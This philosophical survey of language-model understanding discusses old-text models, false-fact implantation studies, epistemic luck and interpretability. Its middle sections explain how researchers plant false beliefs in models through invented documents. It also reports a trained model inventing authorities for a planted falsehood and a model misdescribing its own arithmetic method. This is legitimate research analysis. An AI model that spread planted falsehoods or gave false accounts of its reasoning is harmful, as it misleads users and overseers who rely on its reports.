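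In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They first fine-tuned it with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a modern model to judge its answers, and they accept that this made its behaviour more modern. A third model, Michael Hla's GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters.

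It is hard to keep later text out of the training data of a model meant to learn only from text written before a certain date. TypewriterLM had some information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act because libraries sometimes date a journal's later volumes by the year the journal began, which let those volumes through the filter. Talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 was also trained on some later data.

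Liu (2026) had a harder task in *Lüshi-1840*, because open collections of classical Chinese books carry no publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus mostly ended in 1644 but also contained twentieth-century text. Liu then re-dated the books and trained a new model. Relative to a modern model, the new model needed 38% more bits per character to predict accounts of events after 1840 than accounts of events up to 1820.

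Luo and colleagues tested the English models on 1,744 historical events. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave the correct year and some further correct information, and how the versions without fine-tuning did on two sets of school science questions.

| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff | Science, easier / harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 37% / 24% |
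| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 0.1% | 43% / 28% |
| Talkie | 34.5% | 0.0% | 56% / 36% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | not tested | not tested | 77% / 52% |

The low figures for later events are only weak evidence that little text leaked in, since GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM could not recall most earlier events either.

### The science of which year?

Most of the science questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. On the harder set, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing and TypewriterLM only slightly better. Modern wording may hold these models back. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Even so, the models do not seem to reason well about simple science that has not changed since 1913.

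Nobody seems to have published a test of TypewriterLM's or Talkie's answers on topics in physics or chemistry where the accepted view has changed, such as the ether or the age of the Earth. Levine and colleagues mention Demis Hassabis's question of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, but do not report trying it. The clearest evidence that such models repeat the errors of their period is Kocur's (2026) warning, in *Wieszcz-XIX*, that models trained on Polish text up to 1918 produce antisemitic statements.

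We also shouldn't expect TypewriterLM to hold the views of a scientist in 1913. Its corpus begins in 1700, when chemists were starting to adopt phlogiston, and includes far more text from the nineteenth century than from the twentieth. A chemist in 1913 knew that Lavoisier's theory had replaced Stahl's. The model was trained on both theories, along with Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age and quite possibly Perry's objection to it, and had to infer from context which ideas came later.

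Old text may preserve connections that modern text loses. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), a study of historical publications and patents, raises the concern that models trained on modern text will place "phlogiston" and "ether" far from other scientific terms, although early authors treated them as ordinary scientific concepts. However, placing a word near related terms is much easier than using a theory to predict the result of a new experiment, as Priestley did.

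Modern models represent the past better than Talkie in some ways. In the *Chronologic* (2026) tests of this ability, Talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Talkie scored higher than Gemini on fidelity to the date, 87.7 to 76.7, but Kimi K3, another modern model, scored 94.8. A modern model may therefore resemble a historian who can explain phlogiston theory without believing it.

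If a future old-text model could reason well from the physics of 1890, philosophers would disagree about it much as they do about Priestley. A strict factivist would credit it with understanding only through the true parts of that physics. A moderate factivist would say that it understood how lenses bend light but not how light crosses empty space, because its central claim about the latter, that light is a wave in the ether, would be false. De Regt and Gijsbers would credit it with understanding if it could use the theory to make successful predictions. But all of them require something like grasp, and today's old-text models have shown little of it. Readers may find these models' output intelligible, but that isn't evidence that the models understand the old theories or the world.

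### Planting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a model with 70 billion parameters. For each fact, they prepared a detailed description of a world in which it was true, and a second language model wrote invented textbooks, news articles and other documents set in that world. They then trained the first model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

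One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would use it without prompting, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Models generally applied their planted facts in such tasks. They also kept to most of these facts when the researchers told them they had just been trained on something false, and in debates with another model they often argued back, citing details from the invented world.

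Other methods worked less well. A model given the false claim only in its prompt used it but often abandoned it under pressure. Editing the internal numbers associated with a fact often changed the model's answers about one consequence of that fact but not the others.

A planted falsehood can therefore be part of a connected picture, although many of the connections come from the invented documents. Training on these varied documents spread the false fact more widely than training on paraphrases of the description.

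The method was less successful when a fact conflicted with basic knowledge. One model learned the false law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used this law to solve physics problems, but when researchers asked it what was false in a passage stating the law, it correctly picked out the law. The law also conflicts with the known orbits of the planets. A planet's year is proportional to its distance from the Sun raised to the power 1.5, but under an inverse-cube law it would be proportional to the distance squared. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last 27 Earth years instead of 11.9. Planetary orbits would also be unstable, because a slight nudge would send a planet spiralling into the Sun or away into space.

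The model used the false law in one kind of task and rejected it in another. This is closer to inconsistency than to the careful acceptance of a physicist who uses the ideal gas law within known limits. Elgin would not count the false law as a felicitous falsehood, since its prediction for Jupiter is wrong by a factor of more than two. A moderate factivist would say that, because the law is central, the model doesn't understand gravity, and a strict factivist would say that the law adds nothing to the model's understanding.

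The views differ more about the cake. A strict factivist can say that the model still understands baking through its true beliefs, such as that heat sets the batter. A moderate factivist has to decide whether the temperature is central, and it is clearly more central to baking a cake than to explaining why cakes rise. A non-factivist would note that many cakes would burn at 450°F. It is most reasonable to say that the model understands baking less well than before, and that its account of bakery ovens is partly just a coherent story.

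### Facts in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact, and then tested it on facts it had not seen. On simple questions, the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

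The untrained model often reasoned from a false claim too, but its answers nearly always stated where the claim came from, which resembles acceptance without belief. Training largely removed these attributions. One trained model invented authorities to support its false claim and dismissed the truth as outdated.

The planted facts were still weaker than those in models trained on documents about a single fact, especially when a user pushed back twice. The researchers also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's intermediate states. These words appeared often when the untrained model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they appeared no more often for the planted facts than for true statements. Sutradhar and Roger say a model "believes" a fact when it behaves as if it does. They warn that a further stage of training, which rewarded the model for not mentioning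 the prompt, may have taught it to stay silent rather than to believe the facts.

### A false capital in a guessing game

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on simple false sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each country. They trained matching models on the true sentences, then tested whether each model would act on what it had learned.

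In their game, a board shows the true capital, the false one and six other cities. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. Any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer does not change the pick. The program always follows the same rule, so its pick can change only if the model's answers change.

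| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Game picks false capital: true / false training | Game picks true capital: true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |

Across all eight models, the false capital won 95.8–100% of direct comparisons, but training on the falsehood raised its share of picks in the game by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points.

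Part of this gap comes from the game's tolerance for mistakes. But even on a single question that separated the two cities, the smallest model favoured the false side on only 42% of boards, compared with 27–29% for truthfully trained models. In the direct test, the model continues phrases very similar to those it was trained on, whereas the game never appeared in training. The clearest case is Qwen3.5-9B, which almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly. The game still ended on the true one 96% of the time, so the falsehood was mostly confined to the model's direct answers.

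Gemma's accuracy in the game fell 26 points, but the false capital's share rose only 10, so many of the new mistakes were other cities. If some of the model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program may pick Madrid. A model in this state does not have a connected false picture of Europe, and its true picture has become less reliable.

If we took the direct answer as the model's belief, a moderate factivist would have to say that Qwen3.5-9B has a false central belief about the capital of France. But Gordon tests centrality by considering a wide range of predictions, and the false belief would change few of them. A strict factivist can say that the model's understanding is nearly intact, because the false sentence has replaced little of what the model uses. A non-factivist, who cares about what a person or model can do with a claim, should agree. All three have reason to give the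 game more weight than the direct answer.

### A story without its number

Slocum and colleagues' planted facts spread to other tasks much more than these false capitals did. The studies used different models and tests, but a likely reason is that Slocum and colleagues supplied varied documents that spelled out the consequences of each claim, while the false sentences about capitals stood alone. Tian and Rizoiu's second study, which used real misinformation, supports this explanation.

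In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked the models for summaries and briefings about the fires. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson.

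In 15 of 36 answers, models that had read the misleading posts claimed that police had arrested people for arson, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, while the others gave 133, 13 or 18. The models had learned the story without reliably learning the number. A fact-checker who searched the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false claims.

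In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. When passages gave the correct figure of 24 but used the phrase "arrests for arson", 58% of answers claimed there were arson arrests. When passages gave 183 but described the legal action correctly, no answers did. This shows that models can learn the two parts separately. However, saying that police arrested 24 people for arson is much less misleading than saying they arrested 183, so the 58% figure overstates how often a model would mislead a reader about the fires.

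A moderate factivist would say that a model does not understand the fires if it presents arson as their main story, even if it gets the number right. Strict factivists could credit it with whatever else it gets right about them, and non-factivists would not find its account true enough for a public briefing. The false story gives readers only intelligibility, but the model did not tell it in most of its answers.

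### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can also predict correctly what will happen without having learned why. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting suns, and recorded each solar system as a sequence of 1,000 positions. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next positions. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

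Vafa and colleagues then trained the network on a small number of examples in which the correct output was the gravitational force on a planet. If it had organized its predictions around Newton's mechanics, it should have learned this easily, but it predicted the forces poorly. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the predicted forces. The best formula did not resemble Newton's law and changed with the part of the data they used.

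They generalized the idea into a test for any system with known states, including the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They repeatedly assigned random labels of 0 or 1 to boards, trained the network on a few examples and looked at its predictions for others. One score measures how often the network gives the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board, and another measures how often its predictions differ when the boards differ. Both are necessary because a network that always gives the same prediction would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. The Othello networks tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves.

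A planet's mass barely affects its own path, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow almost the same orbit although the force on them is very different. Unless the orbit network can detect the sun's slight wobble, it may have too little information to work out the size of the force. That might explain why it gets the force wrong, but it is a weaker explanation for why it produces different laws in different parts of the data. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the network failed even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and the reason is still unclear.

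Ptolemy also predicted well without the right explanation, but he had a connected picture that he could use to answer new questions. The network seems to have a collection of separate shortcuts, so it lacks even a coherent false theory of gravity. A strict factivist would credit it at most with true predictions, which are not enough for understanding why planets move as they do. Moderate factivists would agree that it lacks this understanding, because the central explanation is missing. De Regt and Gijsbers could credit it with some understanding of planetary motion because its predictions succeed. But their theory also requires an ability to build on what one has, and the network could not extend its success to forces.

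### Experiments and corrections

Priestley could test his predictions from phlogiston theory in the laboratory. TypewriterLM was trained on many reports of experiments but cannot perform one, and its parameters change only if someone trains it again. A user could describe a new result to it, but this would not change its answers to anyone else. Human scientists do not always revise their views either. Jeffreys kept rejecting continental drift, but his colleagues were able to change their minds.

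Hla has tried to make GPT-1900 respond to evidence. The card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes training in which the model has to work out why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain observations such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. But someone who knew the answer chose the observations for the model, whereas physicists around 1900 had to discover for themselves which ones mattered. The model may also have seen some of the answers, because its training apparently began from the standard GPT-1900, which was trained on some later data.

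When developers correct a model's mistake, the correction may not reach everything that depends on it. By contrast, Perry could recalculate the age of the Earth after changing one of Kelvin's assumptions. Tian and Rizoiu took models trained on false capitals and trained them on the true ones. The corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the game picked it only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had never learned the false capitals reached 88.4% after the same extra training.

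The corrected models had become almost unable to answer the yes-or-no questions, and answered "true" about half the time whatever the correct answer was. They had not gone back to the false capitals, since the game picked one on only 25 of 825 boards. They were like a student who has memorized the right sentence but cannot use it, and nobody in the debate about truth would call that understanding. These results came from models trained with false sentences in place of the true ones. When the false sentences had appeared beside the true ones, the corrected models did much better, and the game picked the true capital 82.7% of the time.

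## Can a language model be right by luck, and does it then understand?

Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models preferred the right capital in a direct test but could not use it to answer yes-or-no questions. Someone who saw only the direct test would have thought the models had learned the capitals. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe this problem using cognitive science's distinction between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. A model can perform well because its training data contained the test questions, or because some superficial pattern in them happens to match the right answers.

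Being right in this way seems to involve the kind of luck that rules out knowledge. But luck can affect a trained system at several points, and not all of them match the cases philosophers discuss.

### Where the luck comes in

Suppose only one web page in a corpus gives the date of an obscure battle, and the date is correct. A model that learned it from this page would have learned a wrong date just as easily if the page had given one. This is close to the environmental luck of Kvanvig's Comanche reader, who happened to pick an accurate book when most were inaccurate. But the reader picked one book, whereas a model trains on the whole library, so Krestnikov's experiments suggest that its answer depends on how common each account is. The comparison also fails for well-known facts. Nearly every writer gives Paris as the capital of France because it is the capital, and if the government had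 moved to Lyon, they would write "Lyon". So a model that learns the capital from them is no luckier than a schoolchild who learns it.

Luck can also enter during training, through the random numbers a model starts from, the order of the text and the point at which developers stop. The models that Wen and colleagues tested kept switching between better and worse rules, so a developer who stopped at the wrong moment would have had a worse model. This kind of luck is closer to being born with good eyesight than to the luck in the thought experiments about barns and clocks. Someone born with good eyesight still knows what she sees. If a finished model applies the right rule reliably, the luck in how it acquired the rule seems equally harmless.

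Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on how a question is worded. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but gives "Hamburg" for a longer sentence with the same meaning. A user who happens to type the short sentence is like the driver who happens to look at the one real barn, so the user's luck is environmental. The comparison fails for the model, because a painted barn front would fool anyone with good eyesight, while the two sentences mean the same thing. If a person answered like this, we would say that she had no settled belief about the capital of Germany.

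Finally, the answer may have no connection to the fact that makes it true. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, considers a model that produces a citation purely from how citations usually look. It might combine a common surname, a likely journal and a recent year, and occasionally such an article will exist. This is intervening luck, as with the partygoer who guesses the cause of Nero's fire.

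### Good advice with a wrong explanation

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports experiments in which a model often gave good advice for bad reasons. The experiments mainly used Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each of ten consecutive rounds, the model received measurements, proposed a cause for the problem, chose a change, and then received the new measurements.

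In one task, the model had to make small programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine code. It received only indirect measurements of the processor's activity, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its cache, a small, fast memory. In the other task, the model had to improve the training of a small image-recognition network by choosing among 24 changes to its settings. It received much more direct measurements, including the network's errors and how unstable its training was.

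Chacón Sartori counted a change as successful if the result improved, and an explanation as successful if the relevant measurement moved as the model had predicted. He reports only these two success rates, but if they cover the same rounds, they limit how often a change could have succeeded when its explanation failed, or the reverse.

| Task | Changes that helped | Explanations that held up | Helpful change, wrong explanation | Right explanation, unhelpful change |
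|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% | 31–59% | 0–28% |
| Tuning a network | 60% | 90% | 0–10% | 30–40% |

For one program, the model recommended vectorization, which makes the processor handle several numbers at once, and explained that this would reduce cache misses. The program became up to 1.27% faster, but the proportion of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. Chacón Sartori calls this epistemic luck and compares it to Gettier's cases.

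The label "luck" doesn't fit well. If 72% of the model's recommendations help, its way of choosing them usually works, so it isn't luck when a particular one does. Chacón Sartori himself attributes this success to decades of good advice about compilers in the training text. The smelter who heated ore with charcoal was not lucky to get metal, although he could not have explained why the recipe worked. The model lacks understanding simply because its explanation is false.

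The model would be right by luck if it had chosen vectorization because of its false explanation. Its true prediction that the program would run faster would then rest on a mistake, as Smith's true belief about Brown rests on her mistake about Jones's Ford. But the model may have chosen by a rule of thumb, and its explanation may have played no part in the choice. People also give explanations that played no part in their choices. In a study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right, but explained their choice by its quality.

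Chacón Sartori could test this by giving the model programs whose data fit in the cache, so that cache misses could not be slowing them down. If the model still recommended vectorization, and it still worked, the explanation was probably not the basis of the choice. He has not run this test, but he did try versions of the models that reason for longer before answering. Their mismatch rate was 20% instead of 50%, but they did not find better changes. This suggests that better explanations did not lead to better advice, although mismatches may have become rarer partly because fewer changes succeeded.

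He argues against the comparison with tacit skill because a craftsman acts well from experience and cannot say how, whereas a model always gives an explanation, but one disconnected from whatever produced its choice. This difference matters to users, because such an explanation can mislead them in a way that the craftsman's silence doesn't. But the difference is only in the explanations, and it doesn't show that the model's good choices are accidents.

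It is less certain how much skill there is to explain. Chacón Sartori does not report how often a randomly chosen change would have helped, and a gain of about 1% is hard to tell from ordinary variation in running time, even with 20 repetitions. In a further experiment, only 33% of the model's changes succeeded when it could see five earlier rounds, and only 20% when it could see ten. He doesn't explain why these figures are so far below 72%. If they are closer to the model's true success rate, some of its successes may have been luck.

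In the other task, the model usually explained the problem correctly but often failed to fix it. In one round it correctly blamed a change of training method for making the network unstable, and then limited the size of each adjustment to the network. The error on new images rose from 0.77 to 1.17. A doctor can understand a disease that she cannot cure, so failing to fix a problem does not by itself show a lack of understanding. However, the model expected this remedy to improve the result, and it was wrong. Answering such what-if questions is part of grasp, so the model understood the network's training only in part. The 90% is also less impressive than it looks, because explaining that training is unstable is easier when the measurements already show it.

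### Many rules of thumb at once

A model's explanations are therefore poor evidence of how it reached its answer, so some researchers look inside the network instead. Beckmann and Queloz survey this work in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) and argue that some networks have internal structures that justify talk of understanding.

Their best example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 wraps round from 126 to 13. At first the network memorized the sums it trained on and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%, compared with less than 1% for random guessing.

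The researchers found that the network had learned to turn each number n into an angle, n/113 of a full turn. To add two numbers, it combines their angles. It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the numbers to be added and k is how many times faster than the basic clock the angle turns. The right answer always scores 1. With k = 1, the answer 14 in the example above scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 for comfort. The network therefore uses five different values of k and adds up the scores. If one of them were 20, for example, 14 would score only 0.44 on that circle, and the total would clearly favour 13.

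The network's answers are not lucky, because its method works for any pair of numbers. The network can't describe the method, since it can output only numbers, but that doesn't make its success any more accidental.

Large language models do ordinary addition less elegantly. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of the sum, about 92, with separate mechanisms that work out the last digit, and gets 95. When the Anthropic researchers who discovered this asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. This is a clear case of a model that can do a task but gives a false account of how it does it. It is better evidence than the compiler experiment because the researchers could see how the model actually got the answer.

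Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which range from memorized text and crude shortcuts to general methods. These mechanisms operate side by side, and sometimes the wrong one determines the answer. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that correctly checks the logical form of simple arguments, but others that respond to the content can override it. The models are less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises about apples than one with sensible premises. If a model accepts the sensible argument only because its conclusion sounds true, it is right by intervening luck, since an invalid argument can also have a plausible conclusion. The model could give the same correct answer without luck if the mechanism that checks logical form determined it.

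Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we cannot tell from even broad success which mechanisms a model relies on, so we should not trust the model as we would a person who explains many facts by a few principles. This is true of success on ordinary questions, but we can distinguish shortcuts from sound methods by asking questions on which they give different answers, such as the absurd arguments about apples.

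A model's collection of rules of thumb may also be reliable enough to count as an ability. Whether the model understands depends on what else it can do with those rules. Someone who adds by estimating the sum and then working out the last digit understands addition if she can also say how making one number ten larger would change the sum.

### Reliable answers that ignore the facts

Suppose a model answers "no" whenever a doctor asks whether a patient has a disease that affects one person in ten thousand. It is right 99.99% of the time, so on Pritchard's definition its true answer about a particular patient isn't lucky, even though the answer doesn't depend on anything about that patient.

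Reynolds's concept of answerability describes what is missing. Reliability is how often answers are right, whereas an answer is "answerable" to the facts if a mismatch between the two could change the answer or lead someone to withdraw it. For example, "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is strongly answerable if it comes from a laboratory instrument that technicians regularly check against standards. It is only weakly answerable, even if it is right, when a model produces it because such figures are common in laboratory reports.

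Reynolds distinguishes the effects of past corrections from the ability to make new ones. Scientists and editors corrected much of the text in a corpus by checking it against the facts, and a model can benefit from their work. But after training, a new fact cannot affect the model's answer unless it reaches the model through, for instance, a search, a measurement or a person who checks its work. A model trained on American newspapers up to 1888 would name Grover Cleveland as President. That answer became false in 1889 and true again in 1893, when he returned to office. A user who asked in 1894 would get a true answer by luck, like the man who looks at the stopped clock.

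For this reason Reynolds assesses the whole system of a model, its tools and its human reviewers. To correct its own errors, the system must receive information about the subject and be able to detect a mismatch, check answers without repeating the model's mistakes, identify what went wrong, and improve the answer in time. Reynolds offers these as conditions for getting and staying right, not as an account of understanding. The laboratory instrument can be fully answerable to the amount of lead in a sample without understanding any chemistry.

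### What each view implies

Kvanvig cares only about how true beliefs fit together, so he could say that a model understands the Comanches even if its corpus only happened to contain mostly accurate books, provided that it can reason from one claim to another. He could say the same of a model that turned out well because its developers happened to stop training at the right time. But tolerating luck would not let him say it of the model that wrongly attributed a faster program to fewer cache misses, since its central claim is false. Nor would it let him say it of a model that answers Berlin or Hamburg depending on how the question is worded, because these answers do not fit together.

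Pritchard would agree about the accurate history, if the model relied on good books in a bad library. He would not credit a model that invents a citation that happens to exist, because that is intervening luck. He also ties understanding to one's own abilities, and a model that has memorized a test lacks the relevant ability that the network adding on a 113-hour clock has. A motley mix of mechanisms is harder to judge, but he could reasonably count it as an ability if the mechanisms work together on new cases.

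The strictest view is that understanding is a kind of knowledge. In Khalifa's version, a person who understands must be able to tell the correct explanation from its rivals. In the compiler task, the model received the cache-miss figures in every round, so it had evidence that its explanation was wrong. Even if the explanation had happened to be right, Khalifa could deny that a model that doesn't use such evidence understands why the program became faster.

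Anyone who holds this view also has to decide whether language models can know anything. In 2024 Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people this question, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists.

| Question | Philosophers: yes / no | Computer scientists: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% / 54% | 34% / 31% |
| Could they know things in theory? | 24% / 33% | 55% / 21% |

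Only 22% of the philosophers denied that non-human entities can know things, so the doubts were specifically about language models. In both groups, more than half agreed with a definition that requires knowledge to come from intellectual virtue, which rules out reaching the truth by accident. The survey dates from when GPT-4 and Llama 3 were recent models, and opinions may have changed since. It also did not ask about understanding. If understanding is a kind of knowledge, a philosopher who answered "no" must also deny that models understand, but Kvanvig could answer "no" and still credit them with understanding.

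DuVall's master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models* (2026), addresses what people can learn from a model's answers. DuVall argues that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but not a credible testifier in the ordinary sense, and that it cannot contribute to a group's understanding. On this view, a model could not be a full member of Rohwer's team of ten fire researchers. It might still supply a true measurement that the others use, like the researcher whose made-up measurement happened to be true.

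### Telling luck from ability

Researchers cannot tell from a single right answer whether a model was lucky. They have to change something and see whether the answers stay right, and what they change determines which kind of luck they can detect.

| Change | Luck it can reveal | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the question | In the wording | Small changes in phrasing can make performance collapse |
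| The conditions, so that shortcuts fail | In the route to the answer | A network trained on Othello games still made legal moves after an opening missing from its training |
| The random start | In the training run | Small networks repeatedly learned to add on the 113-hour clock |
| The mixture of text | In the corpus | Krestnikov's models followed whichever rule was more common |

Rewording the question is the easiest test, and researchers have used it often. Millière and Buckner report that success is often fragile, but that failure does not always show a lack of ability. Modern wording, for example, may have hurt TypewriterLM's performance. A model that passes may still have been lucky in its corpus, because a model that learned the wrong date for the obscure battle would give that date however the user phrased the question.

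Fierro and colleagues illustrate a stricter test, which checks whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. Llama 3 answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses lay eggs. Under a definition of knowledge that requires consistent beliefs, it therefore did not know that platypuses are mammals. This seems harsh, because a zoologist might also say in conversation that mammals don't lay eggs. Under a looser definition that requires only mostly correct predictions, they count the model as knowing.

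Changing the conditions is more informative. In the Othello experiment, researchers trained a network without the games that began with a particular move, about a quarter of all possible games, and it still made legal moves in those games. When they altered its internal record of the board, its moves became legal for the altered board, which shows that it was using the record. But Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks can still confuse different boards.

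Researchers have trained models on ordinary language using only sentences in which the subject stands next to the verb. According to Millière and Buckner, these models still made the verb agree with the subject when many words separated the two, where a rule that matched each verb to the nearest noun would have failed.

Retraining from another random start takes a lot of computation for large models, and the clearest results come from small ones. Beckmann and Queloz report that the networks that learned to add on the 113-hour clock moved from memorizing to a general method in run after run, but only when the researchers used a setting that penalizes large internal numbers. The success therefore depended on that setting rather than on lucky starting numbers. For larger models, comparing copies saved at different stages of training, as Wen and colleagues did, takes less computation and can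 show whether an ability is stable, but all the copies share one random start.

Reynolds proposes two tests for systems that include tools and checkers. The first uses medical questions, some of which depend on published guidelines and others on a current measurement of the patient. Access to records should help mainly with the questions about guidelines, and a measuring tool mainly with the questions about the patient. If records helped equally with both, Reynolds's way of distinguishing these sources of correction would be wrong. The second test compares two equally accurate checkers, one from the same family as the model it checks and one trained separately. If the separate checker makes different mistakes from the model, it should catch more errors than the related one. Reynolds has so far tried the method of analysis only on simulated data.
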